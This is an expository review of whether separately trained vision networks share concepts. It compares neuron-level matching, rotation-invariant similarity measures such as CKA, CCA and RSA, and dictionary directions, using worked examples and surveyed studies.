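# Basis dependence of claims that vision networks share concepts

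## Neurons, directions and what it means for two networks to share a concept

A vision network is a neural network that passes an image through a stack of layers. Each layer turns the numbers from the previous layer into new numbers, and the last layer gives an answer such as "spaniel". Training, rather than a human designer, determines what the layers in between respond to. It starts from random weights, and two networks that start from different random weights end up with different numbers inside. Researchers still often claim that such networks learn the same concepts, such as curves in the early layers, then fur, then dog heads.

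Whether two vision networks share a concept depends on how one compares them. A researcher can compare individual neurons, compare the overall arrangement of images inside each network, or first search each network for a better set of directions and compare those. The same two networks can pass one of these tests and fail another, so the claim that they share a concept is *basis-dependent*, meaning that its truth varies with the directions used to describe the networks.

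Whether vision networks share concepts affects how researchers can study their inner workings. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) imagined a "periodic table of visual features" that researchers could compile once and use on every model. If networks mostly don't share concepts, researchers would have to pick a handful of important models and study each from scratch.

### Activations as points in a space

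When an image goes through a network, every neuron in a layer produces a number, its activation. A layer of 512 neurons gives 512 numbers per image, and these are the coordinates of a point in the layer's *activation space*, which has one axis per neuron. A thousand photographs give a thousand points, and photographs that produce similar activations lie close together. Neuroscientists describe brains in the same way, as Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) explain in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*.

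What counts as a neuron depends on the architecture. A convolutional network applies small filters at every position of the image. Each filter produces a map of its responses, called a channel, and the whole channel counts as one neuron because the filter uses the same weights at every position. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and keeps a list of numbers for each patch, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. In a transformer, "neuron" can mean either a hidden unit in one of the small networks inside the layers (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs) or a single coordinate of the residual stream.

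MLP units and residual-stream coordinates are both sometimes called neurons, but only MLP units have an activation function, a simple nonlinear function applied to each unit's value separately. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) points out that layers read and write the stream through general linear maps. Layer normalization aside, one could therefore rotate the stream's axes and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate, without changing the function the network computes. For this reason, some writers refuse to call these coordinates neurons. Using "neuron" for any coordinate of a layer's activations makes it easier to compare architectures, so long as one remembers the difference.

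### Directions, bases and features

The glossary of Olah and colleagues defines a *feature* as a number that depends on the input. Here, "concept" means a feature that a person can name, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. This definition is loose, partly because "feature" is hard to define precisely. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers three working definitions of the word without committing to any of them.

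A *direction* is a weighted combination of neurons. For example, the sum of a snout neuron, an ear neuron and a fur neuron may track dog heads better than any of the three does alone. A single neuron is the special case with one non-zero weight.

A *basis* is the set of directions chosen to describe a network's activations. Suppose one neuron tracks fur and another tracks curves. A photograph of a poodle might have the coordinates 3 for fur and 1 for curves in the neuron basis. In a basis made of the sum and the difference of the two neurons, the same photograph has the coordinates 4 and 2, even though the network hasn't changed.

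A *rotation*, which here includes reflections, is a change of basis that keeps every distance and angle between activations, so the poodle's activation stays as near to the spaniel's and as far from the lorry's as before. A *permutation* only reorders the neurons, so the curve channel may be number 12 in one network and number 340 in another. Since the numbering is arbitrary, any sensible comparison ignores permutations. Much of the disagreement about shared concepts is over whether a comparison should also ignore rotations.

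A *privileged basis* is one that the architecture or training makes different from its rotations. The cause is usually the activation function. ReLU, the common choice, replaces negative values with zero, one neuron at a time. If the curve neuron's value is −1 for a picture of a plain wall, ReLU sets it to zero without affecting the fur neuron's value. If the axes were rotated first, ReLU would instead clip a mixture of the fur and curve values. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) points out that, for activation functions in general, the special directions need not be the neurons' own axes.

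A *convergent basis* is one that separately trained networks all arrive at, up to permutation. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) distinguishes it from a privileged basis. The distinction is useful because each network could have axes that matter a great deal to its own workings without any two networks having the same ones. For example, one network could have a channel for fur and another a channel for fur-and-curves.

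*Superposition* is the linear encoding of more features than there are neurons. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) write the activations as *y* = *Az*, where *z* lists the features and matrix *A* has fewer rows than columns, so the features have to overlap. Olah and colleagues describe a network that has a clean car neuron in one layer and, in the next, spreads its car feature over neurons that respond mainly to dogs. Superposition is one cause of *polysemantic neurons*, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. A well-known example from Olah and colleagues responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

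A *dictionary* is a learned set of directions, usually more numerous than the neurons. Only a few directions are active for any one image. A photograph of a dog on a beach might activate directions for fur, dog heads, sand and horizons, and leave thousands of others at zero. Researchers mostly learn dictionaries with sparse autoencoders, small networks that reconstruct the vision network's activations from a few active directions.

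*Universality* is the degree to which the same feature recurs in separately trained networks. A detector for left-facing curves would be fully universal if it appeared in every vision network. *Coherence* is the degree to which the images that activate a neuron or direction share something a person can name. A channel is coherent if the twenty images that activate it most strongly all show bicycle wheels, but probably not if they show a mix of wheels, lettering and cats.

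### Two networks with two features

Two features are enough to show that different ways of comparing networks can give different answers. Let *f*₁ be the amount of fur in an image and *f*₂ the amount of curved outline, each centered to mean 0 and scaled to variance 1. Assume that they are uncorrelated.

Network A has two neurons, and each carries one feature: *a*₁ = *f*₁ and *a*₂ = *f*₂. Network B also has two neurons, but they carry mixtures:

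*b*₁ = (*f*₁ + *f*₂)/√2 and *b*₂ = (*f*₁ − *f*₂)/√2.

The division by √2 keeps the variance of each neuron at 1. Four images give these activations:

| Image | *a*₁ | *a*₂ | *b*₁ | *b*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra fur, average curves | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Average fur, extra curves | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Extra fur, extra curves | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Extra fur, few curves | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |

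A *matching score* pairs each neuron of one network with a neuron of the other and averages the correlations within the pairs. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) gives a version that also works for networks of different sizes; for equal sizes it reduces to the best one-to-one pairing. All the variances here are 1, so each correlation equals the covariance. Since *f*₁ has no covariance with *f*₂, its correlation with (*f*₁ + *f*₂)/√2 is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The other three correlations have the same size, but the one between *a*₂ and *b*₂ is negative. Pairing the neurons in order therefore gives 0.71 and −0.71, which average to zero, while pairing them crosswise gives 0.71 twice. The best matching score is 0.71, and since 0.71² is about one half, each neuron accounts for only half the variance of its partner.

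Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) show in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* that when one network has a neuron for each feature and the other mixes *n* features equally in each neuron, the best correlations shrink to 1/√*n*. The earlier 0.71 is the result for two features, and mixing three gives 0.58.

A linear formula can predict each network from the other without error. Adding B's neurons and dividing by √2 gives *f*₁, and subtracting them and dividing by √2 gives *f*₂. The prediction score is therefore 1 in both directions.

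Every pair of images is the same distance apart in network A as in network B, because B's activations are A's after a rotation (strictly, a 45-degree turn and a flip). For example, the first two images in the table lie √2 apart in A. In B they differ by 0 on one axis and by 1.41 on the other, so they are also √2 apart. Rotating either network's activations does not change the score of a *rotation-invariant measure*, so such a measure cannot distinguish A from B. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure that compares how similar each pair of images is in one network with how similar it is in the other, gives a score of exactly 1.

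None of this involves superposition, because B has two neurons for two features, enough for each feature to have its own. Its neurons look polysemantic only because their axes don't line up with the feature directions.

In one respect, the example makes the matching score look better than it is. After a random rotation of a layer of 100 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, the typical correlation between an old neuron and a new one is about 0.1, because each old neuron is spread over 100 new ones. A raw score of 0.4 could therefore be well above chance but far from a match. Matching scores need a baseline, and the natural one is the score after a random rotation.

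### Do the two networks share their concepts?

*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. The definition doesn't specify what has to agree, and researchers answer that question in three ways.

If concepts sit in individual neurons, A and B do not share the concept of fur, because A has a fur neuron and B has none. The two are related, at 0.71, but a person who inspected B's neurons one by one would never label any of them "fur".

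On the view that networks share *geometry*, A and B are the same. Every image has the same neighbors at the same distances, and the neuron axes are an accident of how the network stores the picture. This is an easier test than the first. Kriegeskorte and Wei put the asymmetry neatly: what the individual neurons respond to fixes the geometry, but many different sets of neurons produce the same geometry. (Scale complicates this a little. If network A's fur neuron were three times as strong, the matching score between the old A and the new one would still be 1, since correlation ignores scale, while their CKA would drop to 0.78.)

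On the view that concepts are *dictionary directions*, A and B share fur and curves as long as one can find those directions in B, where they lie at 45 degrees to the axes. Finding them requires the features to be sparse, an assumption the other two views don't need. Suppose most images have hardly any fur or curves, and few have both. The points in A then lie close to the two axes, and the points in B lie close to two lines at 45 degrees to the axes. A method that describes each image with as few directions as possible will find those lines in both networks, and the recovered features will match perfectly. But if fur and curves are independent and follow the same bell curve, the cloud of points is perfectly round in both networks. Every pair of perpendicular directions then looks the same, so nothing in B's activations distinguishes the fur direction from any other. Sparsity also separates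 this view from the geometric one, because networks in superposition can hold the same sparse features in clouds of different shapes.

### The same information or the same units

Much of the disagreement goes away once one distinguishes the claim that the same information can be read out of both networks from the claim that the same concept is a unit of both networks.

A and B satisfy the first. A linear readout of fur puts a weight of 1 on A's first neuron, or 0.71 on each of B's neurons. The squared weights add up to 1 in both cases, so the two readouts do equally well even with a penalty on large squared weights. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) prove more generally that CKA measures how well the best linear readouts of two networks agree, on average over many possible tasks. A high CKA score is therefore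 good evidence about what a later layer, or a researcher with a linear probe, could extract.

Containing the same information is a weak criterion for sharing a concept. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two representations as similar when each contains the same information about the input. By that standard, any reversible scrambling of a network's representation is similar to the original, however complicated the scrambling is. The raw pixels of a photograph of a dog contain all the photograph's information about the dog's head, but nobody would say that the pixels have a dog-head concept. Requiring a *linear* readout is stricter, but A and B still count as equal.

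The second claim is about how the network is built. Deleting the first neuron of A removes fur and leaves curves untouched. Deleting the first neuron of B degrades both features, because the remaining neuron predicts only half the variance of each. An activation function acts on fur alone in A but on mixtures in B. If "the networks share the concept of fur" means that fur is a working part of both, then A and B differ, and no rotation-invariant score could detect the difference. Finding a dictionary direction doesn't establish whether it is a real part of how the network computes or just a convenient description that the dictionary supplies.

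A high correlation doesn't show that two networks share a concept either. Olah and colleagues give the example of a fur-texture detector in one network and a dog-body detector in another. Their activations would rise and fall together on most photographs, so a matching score would pair them even though they represent different concepts.

Which of the three answers deserves belief is partly a matter of what one wants to know, but not entirely. They part on five questions that evidence can address:

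1. Does anything make the neuron axes special inside a single network, so that rotating them would do damage?
2. Do separately trained networks arrive at the same axes, up to permutation, or does each end up with its own?
3. How far does superposition lower the measured similarity of networks that encode the same features?
4. Do sparse dictionaries come out the same from one training run to the next, as they must if they are to serve as a common basis?
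5. Does the choice of basis change which concepts look coherent to a person?

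## The view that shared concepts sit in individual neurons

On this view, training produces a curve detector in each network, and these detectors differ only in their channel numbers. The claim worth defending is that many neurons recur across networks, though hardly anyone claims that all do, that people can recognize what the recurring neurons respond to, and that chance does not explain the recurrence.

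If this view is right, it is convenient, because a researcher can look at the images that activate a neuron, delete the neuron, or trace its weights without first choosing a basis.

### Pairing the neurons of four AlexNets

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, starting each from different random weights. The networks had nearly the same design as AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with five convolutional layers. All four classified just under 59% of the validation images correctly.

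They then ran the validation images through two of the networks and recorded every channel's value at every position of every image. From these values they computed the correlation between each channel of one network and each channel in the same layer of the other. The first layer has 96 channels, so its correlations form a 96 by 96 table.

There are two ways to pair neurons using such a table. The *best-match* procedure (semi-matching, in graph theory) pairs each neuron in the first network with its most correlated neuron in the second, even if that neuron already has a partner. The *one-to-one* procedure (bipartite matching) uses every neuron exactly once and maximizes the total correlation across pairs.

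Suppose network 1 has two curve neurons and network 2 has one curve neuron and one fur neuron. The two curve neurons correlate at 0.9 and 0.8 with the curve neuron in network 2, and at 0.3 and 0.1 with the fur neuron. Best match pairs both of them with the curve neuron, for an average of 0.85. One-to-one matching must pair one of them with the fur neuron, and the highest-scoring option has correlations of 0.8 and 0.3, for an average of 0.55. Li and colleagues suspected that something like this happened in their networks, for example when one network used six neurons for faces and the other used five.

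For many neurons the two procedures chose the same partner, and the best pairs in the first layer had correlations close to 1. Further up, good partners became scarce:

| Convolutional layer | Channels | Share with no partner correlated above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

The neurons that recurred in the first layer mostly detected edges at a particular angle, along with colored blobs. In the second layer, one network had four neurons for green objects and the other had three. The result doesn't seem to depend on using correlation. When Li and colleagues switched to mutual information, which also picks up nonlinear relationships, seven of the eight best first-layer pairs stayed the same.

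The first layer supports the neuron view, but the fourth barely does. A correlation of 0.5 is also a low threshold, since one neuron then accounts for only a quarter of the other's variance.

A neuron without a partner might be unique to its network, or the other network might spread the same feature over several neurons. To find out which, Li and colleagues predicted each neuron from a weighted sum of the other network's neurons, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. On average, 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 of the 256 in the second predicted almost as well as the full layer. In the upper three layers the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues could not explain why. They concluded that small groups of neurons in different networks cover the same subspaces, but that "the specific basis vectors learned are not" shared. The study that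 founded neuron matching therefore supports the neuron view only in part.

### Why best-match scores favor wide layers

The main technical objection to neuron matching is that the best-match procedure can use the same neuron as a match many times and ignores neurons that are never matched. Wider layers contain more candidate matches, so they appear more similar to any layer they are compared with.

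Some of the high correlations between best-matching neurons arise by chance. If the correlations between unrelated neurons follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 100 independent candidates will reach about 0.25 on average, and the best of 10,000 about 0.39. Using more images shrinks chance correlations but doesn't remove the deeper problem, which Khosla and Williams illustrate with three small networks.

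Networks X and Y have three neurons each, and no neuron of X correlates with any neuron of Y. Network Z has six neurons, three that perfectly match X's and three that perfectly match Y's. The best-match scores of X against Z and of Y against Z are therefore both 1, but the score of X against Y is 0. Anyone who saw only the first two scores would probably conclude that X and Y are alike.

Requiring a different partner for each neuron of the smaller network doesn't solve the problem if spare neurons in the larger network can go unmatched. X's three neurons still have perfect partners in Z, so the score is still 1. A rule avoids the problem only if it counts every neuron in both networks. One-to-one matching does this when the networks are the same size. The soft matching score does it for networks of unequal size by splitting each neuron's weight among several partners, and it gives 0.5 for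 X against Z.

Computing the best-match score in both directions is a safeguard that takes less work. In the direction from Z to X, three of Z's neurons match a neuron in X perfectly and the other three have no match, so the score is 0.5, which reveals the mismatch.

Best-match scores are still useful for checking whether a given neuron has a counterpart anywhere in the other network. All of X's concepts are present in Z, but the average score doesn't measure how similar the two networks are.

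### Curve detectors and the universality claim

Olah and colleagues started from single neurons and worked out what each one did before looking for it elsewhere. Their universality claim is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They define a *circuit* as a set of features and the weights that connect them. They define features as directions, so they aren't committed to neurons, but they mostly found it useful to study single neurons.

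Their main example is the curve detector. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, they found a family of neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle. Such neurons are perhaps unsurprising in a vision network, since *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) notes that biologists had already found curve detectors in the visual cortex of animals.

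High-low frequency detectors are a less obvious case. These neurons respond when one side of their field of view contains fine detail and the other side is smooth, as at the edge of a sharp object against a blurred background. The researchers hadn't expected to find this feature, so it's hard to argue that they saw it only because they were looking for it.

The evidence that the InceptionV1 neurons detect curves is strong. Olah and colleagues generated images that maximize a neuron's activation, and the images showed curves. They measured the neurons' responses to artificial curves, and they found that rotating a photograph shifted the activation from one curve neuron to the next. They also identified a curve-detecting algorithm in the weights, then set the weights of replacement neurons by hand. The replacements behaved much like the originals.

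The evidence that the same neurons exist in other networks is much weaker. Olah and colleagues show examples of both families in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four convolutional classifiers with different designs. They also saw them in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. They found these features by inspection and didn't count how many networks lacked them, or what share of a network's neurons had a counterpart elsewhere. They call their own cross-model evidence "anecdotal". It also covers only a couple of low-level features, and not the dog-head detector they describe in InceptionV1.

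They also say that a proper test would characterize several features carefully, show that these features and not merely correlated ones form in many models, and then show that the same weights connect them. Matching by correlation covers many neurons but can't tell a fur detector from a dog-body detector. Inspection can tell them apart, but it is slow.

### Rosetta neurons

In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues took neuron matching beyond copies of a single design. They used eight models. Five of them analyze images: one learned from class labels, one from captions and three from images alone. The other three are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images. The search went as follows:

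1. A GAN generates 1,600 images, and an image-analyzing model processes them.
2. For each pair of neurons, one from each model and from any layer, the method rescales their activation maps to the same size and computes the correlation over all images and positions.
3. It keeps a pair only if each neuron is among the other's five most correlated candidates.
4. After repeating this for the other image-analyzing models, it keeps the GAN neurons that have a partner in every one of them, and groups near-duplicates into one concept.

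Because matches must be mutual, a neuron that matches many others well can't be paired with all of them, which avoids much of the problem with best-match scores.

Typically, about 50 concepts emerged. For the ImageNet class "tench", a fish that anglers often hold up for photos, they included the fish, the person's head, hand and shirt, and contours, shading and skin tone. Nobody supplied labels for these concepts. The three kinds of training differ so much that a quirk of one architecture or one set of labels can hardly explain the overlap. The overlap is therefore probably the best evidence that some neuron-level concepts come from the visual world itself.

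The researchers also used the matched neurons to edit images. They adjusted a GAN's input until a chosen neuron's activation fell, and in this way emptied a glass of beer and cleared the food from a plate. This shows that the neuron tracks the beer, but not quite that it produces the beer, because they changed the input rather than the neuron itself. Direct edits to neurons had caused visible artifacts in large GANs.

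One reason for caution is that correlated neurons can track the context of a thing instead of the thing itself. In one photograph of a dog with its mouth closed, the "tongue" neurons of two models were active where the tongue would have been. Another reason is that the 50 shared concepts involve only a tiny part of the network, even if each covers several neurons. A vision transformer of the size used here has roughly 40,000 neurons in its MLP layers.

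### How the number of shared neurons grows

A mutual-choice rule finds some pairs even between unrelated networks, because the most correlated pair in the table always passes. A raw count therefore needs a baseline, and Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) provide two in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They matched image-analyzing transformers with diffusion-based image generators, on which the 2023 method had failed, and tightened the rule so that each neuron had to be the other's single best match. Untrained networks gave hardly any pairs. Shuffling the image positions for one network, so that the neurons no longer responded to the same input, left between about 20 and 100 pairs, and the number did not grow steadily with model size.

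In trained networks given matching inputs, the number of shared neurons followed *R* = *cN*^α across models from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters, where *N* is the total number of neurons and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. Because α is below 1, the number of shared neurons grows more slowly than the total. The largest models had about 15 times as many neurons as the smallest, so by this formula they have four to seven times as many shared neurons, and the fraction that is shared is between a quarter and a half of the fraction in the smallest models.

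Dravid and colleagues explain this as a competition for clean neurons. They rank the features by importance and assume that the feature of rank *r* has importance proportional to *r*^−β, with β above 1. Let *s*ᵣ measure how cleanly a single neuron isolates feature *r*. The network then maximizes the sum of importance × log(1 + *s*ᵣ), subject to a total budget for *s* that grows in proportion to *N*. The logarithm makes the first bit of cleaning worth more than the last. The best allocation is

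*s*ᵣ = (*r*₀/*r*)^β − 1 for features ranked above a cutoff *r*₀, and zero for the rest.

These values add up to a budget proportional to *r*₀^β, so the cutoff, and with it the number of features that have their own clean neuron, grows as *N*^(1/β). The observed exponents correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. Features past the cutoff are mixed differently in different networks, so their neurons don't match.

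Since β is a free parameter, the model explains why the exponent is below 1 but doesn't predict its value. It does predict that shared neurons should get purer as networks grow. Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most strongly activated each of several hundred neurons and asked whether the images had a single visual feature in common. In OpenCLIP, a family of caption-trained models, the proportion of "yes" answers rose with model size for the shared neurons and fell for the others, which were more often polysemantic. Because the judge is an AI model, the trend is more informative than the exact percentages. Dravid and colleagues also list one newer model, DINOv3, as a failure case.

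These results favor a modest version of the neuron view. Important concepts tend to have their own neurons, and those neurons recur across models. But in larger models most neurons are not shared, and the unshared fraction grows with model size.

### What rotation should do to the match

Work on merging networks gives this view more practical support. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that one can reorder the neurons of one trained network to line up with those of another and then average their weights, which often produces a single network that performs about as well as the originals. If one network had a fur neuron and the other had only mixtures of fur and curves, no reordering would line them up exactly. However, the averaged network sometimes performs worse even when the neurons are well aligned.

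Researchers still disagree about how far individual neurons correspond across models. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) reviews recent large comparisons and describes one-to-one and soft matching scores as meaningfully above chance. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) starts from the premise that individual neurons have no canonical correspondence across models, and instead compares 50 dimensions from each of 162 models.

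Researchers can test the neuron view by comparing the matching score of two separately trained networks before and after rotating the activations of one of them. If the networks share their neurons, the score should fall. With only the fur and curve neurons of network A, a 15-degree rotation would lower a perfect score to 0.97 and a 30-degree rotation would lower it to 0.87, but a random rotation of a real layer should lower the score much more. If each network's axes are instead an accident of its training, the original axes are no better than any others, and the score should stay about the same.

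## The view that networks share only the geometry of their activations

If rotating a network's activations leaves its matching score unchanged, single neurons may be the wrong thing to compare. On the geometry view, two networks share a concept if the same distinctions between images can be read from both populations of neurons. The neuron axes are like the grid on a map, which someone could redraw at another angle without moving the towns. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) starts from the premise that hidden neurons in different networks have "no natural correspondence".

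*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argues that a similarity measure should ignore rotations of a layer's activations but not every linear change. If a network's starting weights have no preferred direction, as is common, applying a fixed rotation to the activations before they reach the next layer leaves every possible course of training as likely as before. Stretching some directions more than others does affect training, because training proceeds fastest along the directions in which activations vary most.

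This argument covers only the weights that read the activations. The ReLU that produced those activations could still make the neuron axes special.

### What the main measures ignore

Let *X* hold the activations of a layer in one network, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron. Let *Y* hold the activations of a layer in the other network for the same images. Both matrices are centered, so each neuron's mean activation over the images is zero. ‖*M*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of *M*.

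*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) comes from neuroscience. It computes how dissimilar each pair of images is in *X* and in *Y*, then takes the rank correlation between the two lists of dissimilarities. A thousand images give 499,500 pairs, and the score is 1 if the pairs have the same order in both networks.

*Linear CKA* is among the most widely used measures, according to the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025). Its formula is

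CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖).

The numerator of linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is the sum of the squared covariances between every neuron of one network and every neuron of the other, up to a constant factor that cancels. Kornblith and colleagues point out that the same number can be computed from pairs of images. For each pair, one takes the dot product of the two images' centered activations in each network, multiplies the two networks' dot products together, and adds up the results over all pairs.

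The formula also shows why rotations don't change CKA. A rotation spreads the correlation over more pairs of neurons but leaves the sum of the squared correlations unchanged. In networks A and B from the two-feature example, all four correlations between neurons are 0.71 in size, and their squares add up to 2. Comparing A with itself gives two correlations of 1 and two of 0, and their squares also add up to 2. The denominator is 2 in both cases, so CKA is 1 both times.

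*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds a weighted sum of *X*'s neurons and a weighted sum of *Y*'s neurons that correlate as strongly as possible. It then repeats this with sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones until no dimensions remain. A common score is the average of these correlations, ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on.

*Procrustes distance* is the difference that remains after rotating *Y* to fit *X* as closely as possible. It is zero for a perfect fit. Its basic form requires both layers to have the same number of neurons.

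| Measure | Formula | Ignores reordering of neurons | Ignores rotation | Ignores rescaling of the whole layer | Ignores any invertible linear change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching score | average correlation of paired neurons | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| RSA | rank correlation of the two lists of dissimilarities | Yes | Yes, for Euclidean or cosine distance | Yes | No |
| Linear CKA | ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
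| Mean CCA | (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ)/*p* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Procrustes distance | smallest ‖*X* − *YQ*‖ over all rotations *Q* | Yes | Yes | No, unless one scales both layers to the same size first | No |

Many researchers use correlation distance for RSA, which subtracts each image's average activation across neurons. That average depends on the axes, so the RSA result can too. The image with extra fur has activations 1 and 0 in network A, but 0.71 and 0.71 in network B. Because the activations in network B don't vary across neurons, the image's correlation with any other image is undefined there.

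Of these measures, CCA ignores the most differences between networks. Strengthening network A's fur neuron lowers CKA between the old and new versions, but CCA between them would still be 1. This tolerance prevents CCA from distinguishing wide layers. If a layer has as many neurons as there are images, some weighted sum of its neurons can reproduce almost any pattern of responses to those images, so CCA finds a perfect match between any two such layers. Kornblith and colleagues prove that every measure that ignores all invertible linear changes has the same defect.

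Another test of the measures used ten networks of the same ten-layer design, trained from different random weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The task was to find, for each layer of one network, the most similar layer in another. Under linear CKA, that layer was at the same depth 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% under linear regression and 1.4% under mean CCA. With transformers, all the measures did better than chance. So CKA is good at telling layers apart, but the test can't establish how alike the networks are, because it assumes that layers at the same depth should match.

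### Matching groups of neurons

Three neurons in one network might together do what three neurons do in another, even if no neuron in the first group matches one in the second. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) looked for such groups in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*.

One method treats each neuron as a vector of its activations across images. Two groups of neurons match if weighted sums of the neurons in either group can reproduce every neuron in the other, with an error no larger than a chosen fraction of that neuron's length. In the two-feature example, A's fur neuron matches neither neuron of B, since the best prediction from either one alone leaves an error of 71% of the fur neuron's length. But A's two neurons together match B's two neurons exactly.

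Wang and colleagues' algorithm finds the largest match in a layer by starting with all the neurons of both networks and repeatedly discarding any that the other network's remaining neurons can't reproduce. The similarity score is the share of neurons left when no more can be discarded. They also broke matches down into ones that can't be split further. Individual neurons would correspond across the networks if many of these were one-to-one, but only groups of neurons would if they were large.

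Wang and colleagues trained networks from two families of convolutional classifiers, VGG and ResNet, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using five different sets of starting weights in each experiment. In most convolutional layers, few neurons were part of any match, and in deep networks almost none were. More neurons matched in layers near the input and in some near the output. They attributed this to the networks receiving the same images and giving the same answers. Even in these layers, small matches were rare.

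This result counts against the neuron view, but it is also a problem for the geometry view, because every neuron would be matched if the two spaces were the same up to rotation. Wang and colleagues left open whether the networks learn different representations or their measure is a poor one.

Results from Kornblith and colleagues suggest that the measure is at least part of the problem. They found that two CIFAR-10 networks agree closely along the directions in which activations vary most, but these directions span a much smaller space than the whole layer. In the last hidden layer, which has 64 neurons, the shared space has about 10 dimensions, the same as the number of classes. A typical neuron probably mixes shared and unshared directions, and the group-matching rule rejects it because of the unshared part. If the other network accounts for 70% of a neuron's squared activation, the remaining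 error is √0.3, or about 55% of the neuron's length, so the neuron drops out at any tolerance below that. Each neuron that drops out also makes the others harder to reproduce. The low scores are therefore compatible with networks sharing a substantial part of a layer's geometry, but not all of it.

### How many dimensions networks share

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, measured how widely networks share each dimension. They used three sets of trained networks:

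- 20 networks of one design (ResNet-18), trained to classify small photographs from different random weights
- 19 networks with different architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers, all trained on ImageNet labels
- nine networks of one design (ResNet-50), trained on different tasks, such as classifying objects, identifying how an image had been rotated, and solving jigsaw puzzles

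They also included 20 untrained networks for comparison.

For each channel they kept only the largest activation anywhere in the image, which discards information about position. They then computed the *principal components* of each layer, which gave more than 200,000 dimensions in total. The first principal component is the direction along which the images vary most, the second is the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on.

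To score a dimension's universality, Chen and Bonner predicted its values from a weighted sum of another network's activations, taken from all sampled layers. They fitted the weights on some images and computed the correlation between predicted and actual values on others. They repeated this with each of the other networks and took the median correlation. A dimension that recurs in nearly every network scores close to 1.

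The scores ranged from 0 to 1, but in all three sets of trained networks most dimensions scored near 0. The few universal dimensions appeared at every depth, and in late layers they captured more than brightness and color. Chen and Bonner took the 100 most universal dimensions from the last hidden layer of the networks trained on different tasks, and found that these grouped images into people, sports, animals and food. Image similarities on these dimensions correlated at 0.37 with caption similarities, compared with 0.00 for the 100 least universal dimensions.

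They then used RSA to compare each network with brain scans of eight people who had looked at the same photographs. When they kept only the ten or even the five most universal dimensions of each network, the scores barely fell, and the average score rose slightly in all three trained sets.

Two networks can have similar overall geometry even though most of their dimensions differ, because distances between images depend mainly on the high-variance dimensions, which tend to be the universal ones. This supports a modest version of the geometry view. Ten dimensions are enough for the similarity to the brain that RSA detects, but different people's brains may share more than ten with each other. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* finds that people's visual cortices share dimensions far beyond the few with high variance.

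A high universality score also doesn't prove that networks learned the same thing. Untrained networks had universal dimensions too, such as broad brightness gradients, because they all received natural images. These dimensions resembled the brain data much less than the universal dimensions of trained networks did.

### Scores that rise with width and depth

One objection to the geometry view is that some of the similarity is an artifact of network size. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) tests a 2024 hypothesis that representations grow more alike as models become larger and more capable, even between image and language models.

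Linear CKA should be 0 for two layers of uncorrelated neurons that respond to images at random, but with 1,024 neurons in each layer and 1,024 images it is about 0.5. The score for such layers is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*), where *d* is the number of neurons in each layer and *n* the number of images, so it reaches 0.89 with eight times as many neurons as images. When layers are this wide, each image is much more similar to itself than to any other image. This pattern appears in both networks and raises their CKA score.

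Depth adds to the problem because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score. Comparing a 12-layer network with a 24-layer one this way gives 288 chances for a high score.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the images for one network, so that the rows no longer correspond, and recomputing the score a few hundred times. If they report the best of many layer pairs, they also take the best pair after each shuffle. They then subtract the level that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed from the raw score, and rescale the result so that a perfect score is still 1. If that level is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

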